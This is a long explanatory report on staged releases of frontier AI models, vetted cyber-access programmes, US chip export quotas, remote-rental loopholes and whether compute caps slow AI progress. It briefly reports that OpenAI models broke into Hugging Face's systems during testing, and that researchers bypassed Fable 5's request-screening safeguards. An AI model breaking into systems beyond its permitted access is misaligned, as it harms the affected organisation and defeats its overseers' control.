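Between release stages, OpenAI shared larger versions of the model with outside researchers. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, and the version half its size scored 6.72. OpenAI could therefore see that releasing the full version would add little to the danger it was worried about.

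The delay could limit access only until someone else released a similar model. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. For about the last ten weeks of the delay, OpenAI was withholding a model while anyone could download a rough equivalent. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This doesn't show whether the delay helped, since a model that was never very dangerous would have produced the same result.

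### Claude Mythos

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic wanted the organisations that maintain important software to fix it before attackers had similar tools.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | About 150 more |
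| 9 June | The public (Fable 5, with safeguards); existing partners (Mythos 5, with fewer) |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 6 October | Vetted security workers, at three levels of access (Mythos 5.1) |

The first group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic chose the others because they built or maintained critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a rough measure of how important the organisations in the second group were. For most of them, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. They came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements. Anthropic had limited time because it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

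Access widened unevenly, from 50 organisations to 200 in eight weeks and then, one week later, to anyone with a suitable account. No token bucket of reasonable size would allow that last jump. Anthropic relied on safeguards to make it safe, and from June it mainly restricted what people could ask rather than who could ask. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but with Fable 5 smaller AI systems check each request and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model.

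Defenders therefore had a nine-week head start, or a few weeks more if they were partners who had begun before the announcement. In the first month they found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

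Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By that date, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

An outside count a few months later was no more encouraging. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public record of flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Anthropic listed 26,153 findings, but fewer than 10% had reached a maintainer, and the record showed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Garrity's employer sells data on software flaws and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the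 numbers come from Anthropic. They exclude repairs that partners such as Mozilla made to their own code.

The head start therefore gave the most help to organisations with their own engineers. A longer delay would have helped volunteer projects only if more people had been available to fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 100 flaws a week in a group of projects whose maintainers can fix 20. After nine weeks, 720 flaws remain, and after eighteen weeks, 1,440. A schedule for releasing such models should therefore depend on how many flaws people have fixed rather than how many weeks have passed.

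### The government's part in the Mythos release

Anthropic discussed Mythos Preview with US officials from the beginning, but it made the decisions about the early stages itself. CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the wider access.

Ten days later, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the government responded with an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off every customer the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a clear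 legal process.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique in more than 99% of cases (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government first let Mythos 5 return to selected US users and then lifted the controls altogether. Anthropic promised officials early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason to avoid another shutdown (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

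The episode shows how completely and crudely a government can withdraw access. A rule about foreigners also cut off Americans, including people who were using the model to repair software. The rule came without published criteria or an end date. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that companies would "have to perform for decision makers and hope they make the cut".

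### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI selects users mainly by verifying who they are. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and announced in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues against deciding centrally who may defend themselves and favours objective checks that software can increasingly carry out. Only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use the least restricted version, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

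OpenAI released the next version, GPT-5.5, to its customers in April, and two weeks later gave defenders of critical infrastructure a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the variant was meant to refuse fewer requests, not to be much more capable. Defenders got no head start. OpenAI was instead rationing what the model would do, and defenders could use it for things it refused to do for others, with no fixed end to this advantage.

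In OpenAI's tests of sensitive security tasks, a later variant, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95% of requests, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% (Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*). By then OpenAI had put its vetted access into a programme called Daybreak, which offers general models with looser safeguards at its "Blue" level and the specialised models at its "Red" level.

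Early testers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to stage attacks on critical systems and confirm serious flaws. OpenAI researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one operating system, each of which could give an intruder more control. They also found two flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed one.

OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra over time. In August it slowed the model's development because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. In September it concluded that Astra had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), access for advanced security work went first to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue users to follow. The testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI set no date for widening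 access, but told Fortune (2026) that it would do so once it was confident in the model's behaviour.

For ordinary use, the stages were much shorter. Selected Daybreak organisations got Astra on 3 September, and OpenAI promised it to paying customers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair, defenders can do little in a few days, so the protection had to come from Astra's safeguards. The wait still annoyed customers, and Altman apologised for it.

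The government did not order the delay. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security work could keep up (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Customers keep the models they already have. The company also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and assigned more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Separately, it waits 14 days before using a new model in AI research.

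Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The government did not require it either, although Amodei called for a law that would let regulators block a model's release and even its internal use.

By early December, defenders had had only a few days to benefit. How much they gain will depend on whether they can use the new models during the pause. If they can, they get a head start like the one Mythos Preview gave. If nobody outside Anthropic can, they get time to repair flaws that older models have already found. That may be more useful while maintainers have such a backlog, but defenders would learn nothing about the flaws that only the new models can find.

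### Usage limits on paid plans

AI companies also limit how much subscribers can use their services, but they do this to ration their chips, not for safety. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that they had to buy usage credits. Even vetted security workers face such limits. Someone on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan can get approval to use Mythos models but must pay for all use with credits.

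An allowance that lapses at a reset, like a permit about to expire, encourages people to use what is left on work of little value. Anthropic saw a more extreme response in 2025, when its main limit renewed every five hours. Some subscribers kept its programming tool running day and night, and others shared or resold their accounts. A week has more than 33 five-hour periods, and someone who works ordinary office hours uses perhaps ten of them, so a subscriber who exhausted every period could use over three times as much. Anthropic added weekly limits that August.

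The temporary offer on Fable 5 gave people a reason to bring work forward to the first week of July, when those who had waited through the suspension were also returning. A provider can spread out such peaks by giving customers different reset times, as Los Angeles did when it staggered the expiry dates of its pollution permits. But these limits are not caps, because credits, like California's price ceiling, let anyone who pays enough use more. This suits a company short of chips but would defeat a limit on dangerous uses.

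### Who gains from restricted access?

Restricted access gives some firms an advantage over their competitors. Anthropic's first partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies with many smaller rivals. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview. A public regulator would face the same lobbying but would usually have to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

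One reply is that the purpose determines the choice of partners. Repairing a widely used operating system protects the small businesses that use it as well as its maker, and the maker is best placed to do the repair. The partners' advantage also shrinks when the model becomes public. This reply is more convincing for companies that repair their own products than for those that sell security services, because security sellers can win lasting customers during a head start.

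Companies can also admit more people. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reported that Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services (OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). Anthropic accepts individuals at the lowest level of its programme and aims to answer them within two days. In August it set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)).

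Wider access is fairer but weakens control. If each approved organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of its account in a year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 5% with 50 organisations and 86% with 2,000. Offering different levels of access eases this trade-off, since most defenders never need the most dangerous functions.

### Can outsiders check the model?

People without access have to rely on the developer's account of what a model can do. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and rejected the common belief that its Mythos model finds flaws better than other models. It is reasonable to doubt a developer's account, because a company gains publicity by describing its product as too powerful to release.

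Anthropic replies that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. The usual practice is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a repair, before publishing them. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistage attacks, which counts against Schneier's view. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, assessed 1,752 of the flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were serious.

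In Garrity's comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while the maintainers of the same software rated 51.3% as serious. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one vulnerability. The outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model finds many real flaws, but suggests that the model exaggerates their severity. The public release of Fable 5 hasn't settled the matter, because its safeguards block the abilities that outsiders would want to test.

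### The gap between internal and public models

When a developer delays a release, its own staff can keep using the model. Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model stronger than any it had released, for tasks including programming and generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). Anthropic had no plans to release it. The public, and legislators in particular, may judge the state of AI by models that are months out of date while the developer uses the better one to build its successor.

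Developers can answer that their own staff are few and easy to monitor compared with millions of customers. That is a good reply to concerns about malicious users, but not to concerns about the model itself. OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, so no limit on customers would have stopped them.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. Amodei's proposed law would go further by requiring companies to assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, and to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

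## What happened when the United States wrote compute quotas into export law?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the closest thing yet to a national release schedule for compute. The rule capped the advanced chips that most countries could import through 2027 and gave approved companies allowances that rose every quarter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never enforced it, so its effects on buyers can only be predicted.

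The rule was meant to control where AI chips went, not to slow AI as a whole. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not move a critical technology offshore and the world's AI should run on American systems. Officials also wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. They set no limit on chips inside the United States, so a chip that a Malaysian company could not buy might have gone to Texas instead.

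### Three groups of countries

Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Every other country, from Switzerland and Poland to India and Yemen, had a quota.

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulation, each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve applications up to that total and refuse any beyond it. It could raise a country's quota by up to 100% if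 that country's government gave the US government suitable assurances.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards a country's quota, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for each buyer.

*The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as keeping the middle group of countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10^26 FLOP. The quota alone could not have done that, because 50,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days at full speed, or about two months at 40% of full speed. The rule therefore also barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models in these countries without permission.

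### The schedule for approved companies

A company that met strict security standards could apply to become a "National Validated End User" in a particular country. If approved, it would have its own cap there, separate from the country's quota.

| Quarter | Cap per company per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | |
| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 50% |
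| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 33% |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 20% |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 42% |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 29% |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 23% |
| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 19%, then none |

The cap was set to rise by 20,000 H100s each quarter at first and by 50,000 from the second quarter of 2026, so its percentage growth would have slowed within each stage. Over the first two years, the cap would have grown eightfold, while frontier compute, doubling every six months, would have grown 16-fold.

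These figures capped the total number of chips a company had installed, not the number it bought each quarter, so a company could replace failed chips without using up more of its cap. The schedule had no equivalent of the token bucket's limit on saved permits, so a company that installed nothing until the end of 2026 could then have installed 270,000 H100s at once. Companies could not borrow from later quarters.

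The schedule also did not limit a country's total compute. Five approved companies could together have installed 1.6 million H100s in one country by 2027, 32 times its basic quota.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could seek a universal approval, which set limits as percentages of a company's total AI computing power instead. They could place up to 25% of it outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with the equivalent of 1 million H100s could put 70,000 in India, and if it doubled its total it could put 140,000 there. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents US chip companies, complained that this would favour a few large cloud providers. Its members wanted to sell more chips abroad, but the complaint is supported by the fact that percentage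 limits let larger companies place more computing power in each country.

### How buyers would probably have responded

Each country's whole quota of 790 million TPP was available from the start, first come, first served, rather than released in quarterly steps. Alaska's halibut catch worked the same way before boats had individual shares. A single large cloud company could have taken a country's entire quota. The Semiconductor Industry Association predicted that companies would apply early, ask for more chips than they needed, and use applications to block competitors.

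BIS partly guarded against speculative applications by requiring a purchase order and generally licensing no more than the quantity ordered. But the order could depend on BIS approving the licence, so a company might have risked little by applying speculatively. BIS also planned to count chips against the quota when it licensed them, so a company could have used up quota with chips that had not yet arrived.

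CSIS expected governments to step in and decide which national projects got the chips. That might have stopped companies from rushing to get them first, but officials would then have needed to know who could use the chips best, with no resale market to correct their mistakes.

The exemption counted everything that one ultimate parent company received from all sellers, so a buyer could not have increased its allowance by splitting orders among sellers or creating subsidiaries. However, 30 unrelated companies could each have imported 1,700 H100s in a year, for a total slightly above the country's three-year quota. The allowance also reset every January, so a buyer could have used two years' worth within a few weeks.

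A company with large plans would have done best to seek approved status, which would have exempted it from the shared quota and given it a cap that grew to more than six times that quota. In return, the company would have had to meet demanding security rules, remove certain Chinese equipment from its supply chain and report its chips twice a year. Its government would also have needed an arrangement with the US government.

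Delay could have cost developers more than any of these conditions, because they borrow heavily to build data centres and need customers soon after opening them. CSIS predicted that owners still waiting for approval would lease their buildings to American or allied cloud companies that already had it. In that case, the quotas would have affected who controlled the chips in Malaysia more than the number of chips there.

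### A fixed quota in a changing market

CSIS calculated that the 50,000-H100 quota would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 13,000 of the later GB300s, and concluded that the limit would shrink in practice. But the smaller number of chips would have the same total computing power. A quota set in TPP tightens only relative to what users need and what their competitors have. If an ordinary data centre needed four times as much computing power in 2027 as in 2025, the same quota would support a quarter as many data centres.

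The small-order exemption had the same problem. The total processing performance (TPP) of some Semiconductor Industry Association members' products had risen nearly fourfold in two years, so an exemption meant for ordinary business orders would soon have covered only a few hundred of the newest chips.

Better methods let a country do more with the same number of chips. If such methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, 50,000 H100s could do in 2027 what had taken 200,000 in 2025. A quota of this kind could therefore leave a country further behind the frontier while still letting it build models that officials had once considered dangerous.

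Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) notes that the quotas also left out less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H20, so a buyer who had used up a quota could have added those instead. The Semiconductor Industry Association was concerned that the rule would count too much. It warned that officials might count the same chip several times as it moved between factories in different countries, and that replacements for failed chips could use up a country's quota.

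### A three-year plan that lasted four months

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) described the quotas as a three-year roadmap that would make planning easier for industry. CSIS thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the rule. Instead, BIS announced in May 2025, just as companies were due to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

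Companies that had doubted the limit would last were right. A Malaysian firm would have lost nothing by ignoring the schedule, and would have wasted money if it had paid for the security work to earn a larger cap in 2027, because it turned out not to need one.

### The limit on H200 sales to China

The next quota applied to China itself. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the same generation as the H100, and began to judge applications individually. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits total shipments of each eligible product to China and Macau to 50% of the computing power of that product shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia has sold 1 million H200s for use in the United States, it can send up to 500,000 to China, which is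 at most a third of the combined total.

The limit counts US sales from the product's launch to the date of the application. Nvidia had already been selling the H200 for some time, so Nvidia began with a large unused allowance, like a token bucket that starts full. Every two additional H200s sold in the United States allow one more to be sold to China. Once American buyers switch to newer chips, the allowance stops growing. Sales of new products can't add to it, because the policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it.

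Exporters also have to show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test each shipment. Neither condition limits monthly or yearly sales to China, so Nvidia could use its entire allowance as soon as it had licences and buyers.

In practice, China's government was a tighter constraint. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Beijing was restricting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. The chips in Hong Kong alone equaled 12 of the Diffusion Rule's country quotas. To export that many under the limit based on US sales, Nvidia would need to have sold at least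 1.2 million H200s in the United States.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. This figure covers the whole Hopper generation, not only the H200. At about $25,000 each, the price that CSIS's figures imply for an H100, those sales would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips. If the 600,000 figure is right, Nvidia must have sold most of those chips in other quarters. It stopped these shipments in November and gave no reason.

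### Renting turns a fixed quota into one that can be passed on

All these quotas applied to the shipment of chips, but a developer can use chips remotely without owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese company therefore could not buy them for its own data centre in Malaysia unless the seller had a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent the Chinese company access to them over the internet.

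BIS had long advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The Diffusion Rule would have narrowed this gap by treating some rentals for training advanced models as likely to lead to an illegal export, while still allowing rentals for inference. The gap reopened when BIS dropped the rule (Mondaq, *Throwing Away The Toaster*, 2025).

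A ban on selling quotas loses much of its effect if the holder can rent out the chips. Suppose a Malaysian operator has permission to import 10,000 chips and may not sell either the chips or the permission. Local customers would pay $2 an hour for each chip, while a Chinese developer would pay $3. By renting to the developer, the operator earns an extra $10,000 an hour, or almost $88 million a year if the chips run constantly. An inspector would still find every chip in Malaysia, even though the Chinese developer was using them.

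Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China, where US rules bar it. A permit to import one rack would be worth roughly the $2.2 million difference, although some of that difference pays smugglers for their risk.

In *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, Jacobs cites a Financial Times report that both Chinese companies had moved some training of their latest models to data centres in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. Tencent arranged to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, the lease would be twice what the Diffusion Rule would have allotted to a whole country.

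For a regulator, renting has one advantage over smuggling, because the chips remain with an owner who can cut off the customer.

### How much compute do Chinese companies rent?

Nobody has a reliable count of China's total compute. In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk made two separate estimates, from the supply of chips and from what Chinese models seemed to need, and both came to about 2.8 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives that figure only to within a factor of ten, partly because so little is known about rentals. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* revised the estimate in November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* also reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

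| Estimate | Rented compute (H100s) | China's total (H100s) | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | about 1 million | 2.8 million | over a third |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | 1.2 million | about 6 million | about a fifth |
| Institute for Progress, forecast for the end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% |

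ChinaTalk's April figure for rentals and its November total follow from the shares it gives. The estimates for 2026 agree fairly well on rented compute and differ mainly on how much compute China has in total. They are not fully independent, because analysts use much the same public information.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. That is more than their share of China's total compute, because rented chips usually sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

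### The licence for remote access

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to rentals. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s, which would take more than four years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations.

The rule sets a threshold rather than a quota, since BIS can approve any amount above 12 million TPP. ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for deciding each case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, so a developer can't avoid the rule by spreading one training run over several connected sites. Inference is easier to divide. On a plain reading, a company could rent 750 H100s in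 each of 100 unconnected data centres to serve its customers without any site passing the threshold.

The control also applies to chips that have already left the United States. An operator that starts renting existing chips to a restricted company above the threshold needs permission, even though the original export was legal. Exporters must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or posts people see. ChinaTalk notes that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

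Nvidia had reportedly imposed its own quota before this. The Financial Times found, according to Tom's Hardware, that Nvidia had told its cloud partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The requirement applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Under such a quota, an operator with 10,000 chips could rent at most 4,900 to Chinese customers, and would need other customers before it could rent more to Chinese ones. One Singapore company said that non-Chinese customers were hard to find outside the United States.

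Operators that already exceed the BIS threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. A rush to rent before then looks unlikely. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in Asian data centres, which suggests that some operators cut back early. Lin reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu was already late with a model due in November, and that a source thought the new restrictions could delay it into 2027. The rule was only days old when Lin's report appeared, so it can't explain the whole delay.

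Enforcement will be harder than for a quota on chips, because inspectors have to rely on contracts and ownership records to learn who is using the machines. A customer can also rent through an intermediary. The legal basis is uncertain too. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and then issued the rule without that legislation.

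## Does capping compute slow the growth of capability?

Export quotas limit where chips go. To slow AI itself, a cap also has to allow for better methods, which let developers do more with the same chips. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates multiply too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that pace, a developer limited to the chips it has today will still have about six times as much effective compute next year.

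| Physical compute | Effective compute after one year | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Grows fourfold a year (the recent pace) | 24-fold | 2.2 years |
| Grows 1.58-fold a year | 9.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Stays flat | 6-fold | 3.9 years |
| Shrinks to a third each year | 2-fold | 10 years |

On these figures, a flat cap makes a given advance take about 1.8 times as long. A cap that started at 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^24 within three years to hold growth to twofold a year. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about three years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, but only 43 days to perform 3.7 × 10^24. Inspectors would therefore have to watch many more data centres each year.

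Even a ceiling as low as the 10^24 FLOP in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would only delay the growth of capability. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, developers under that ceiling could match today's models trained with 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half years.

### Would methods keep improving?

Efficiency might not keep rising sixfold a year under a cap, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need chips. Suppose progress in efficiency depends only on the compute used for experiments. At sixfold a year, efficiency doubles every 4.6 months, and in that time compute growing fourfold a year rises 1.71-fold. Steady progress would then mean that each doubling needed 1.71 times as much experimentation as the one before. If all compute were frozen, the next doubling would take 6.1 months, the one after that 10.5 months, and the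 third 18 months. Efficiency would rise eightfold in just under three years, compared with 216-fold over three years at the old pace.

AI could reverse this result, because models now do some of the research. Suppose each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research a chip can do. Each doubling still needs 1.71 times as much research as the last, but the same chips can do twice as much, so it takes only 85% as long. The next three doublings would take 6.1, 5.2 and 4.5 months, and progress would accelerate without any added chips. Whether this happens depends on whether AI's ability to find new methods grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. In one of METR's *Notes*, Whitfill and Cunningham discuss a paper that models this feedback.

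Both calculations assume a freeze on all compute. A cap on the size of training runs would still let companies run as many small experiments as their chips allowed, so efficiency would probably keep rising at about the same rate.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a figure that backslashN notes includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had usually been too high. Outsiders judge efficiency by comparing a model's test scores with their estimate of its training compute, so if they overestimated compute for recent models in particular, efficiency has been rising faster than they calculated.

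Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the compute used to train a finished model does not include the compute used in the experiments that produced its methods. A company could use little compute for each final training run and a great deal for those experiments.

*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks progress could speed up as AI takes over more research into methods, even if training runs barely grow. Since June, Anthropic has recommended regulating large developers' models from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. Under a cap on FLOP, that efficiency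 would instead help Anthropic by letting it build a stronger model than its rivals within the limit.

backslashN points out that the disclosure also weakens Plan A. The plan assumes that companies can safely publish their research methods because inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, much smaller clusters may be able to exploit those methods.

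METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on the pace of development. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and saw internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

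METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Ruling out faster growth in compute still leaves open how much progress depended on compute growing at its usual rate. No company has yet tried to keep up this pace of progress with a fixed stock of chips.

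In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considers this very weak evidence, partly because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Anthropic has also reported that its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If people produce code many times faster but models improve only twice as fast, something other than programming must be holding research back. A shortage of chips for experiments is a plausible cause, and a limit on research compute would make it worse.

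METR saw no sign that a lack of compute, data or ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this assessment, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Readers can't check the assessment either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Unfortunately, a regulator would need those same details to choose what to cap. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena the full report. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.)

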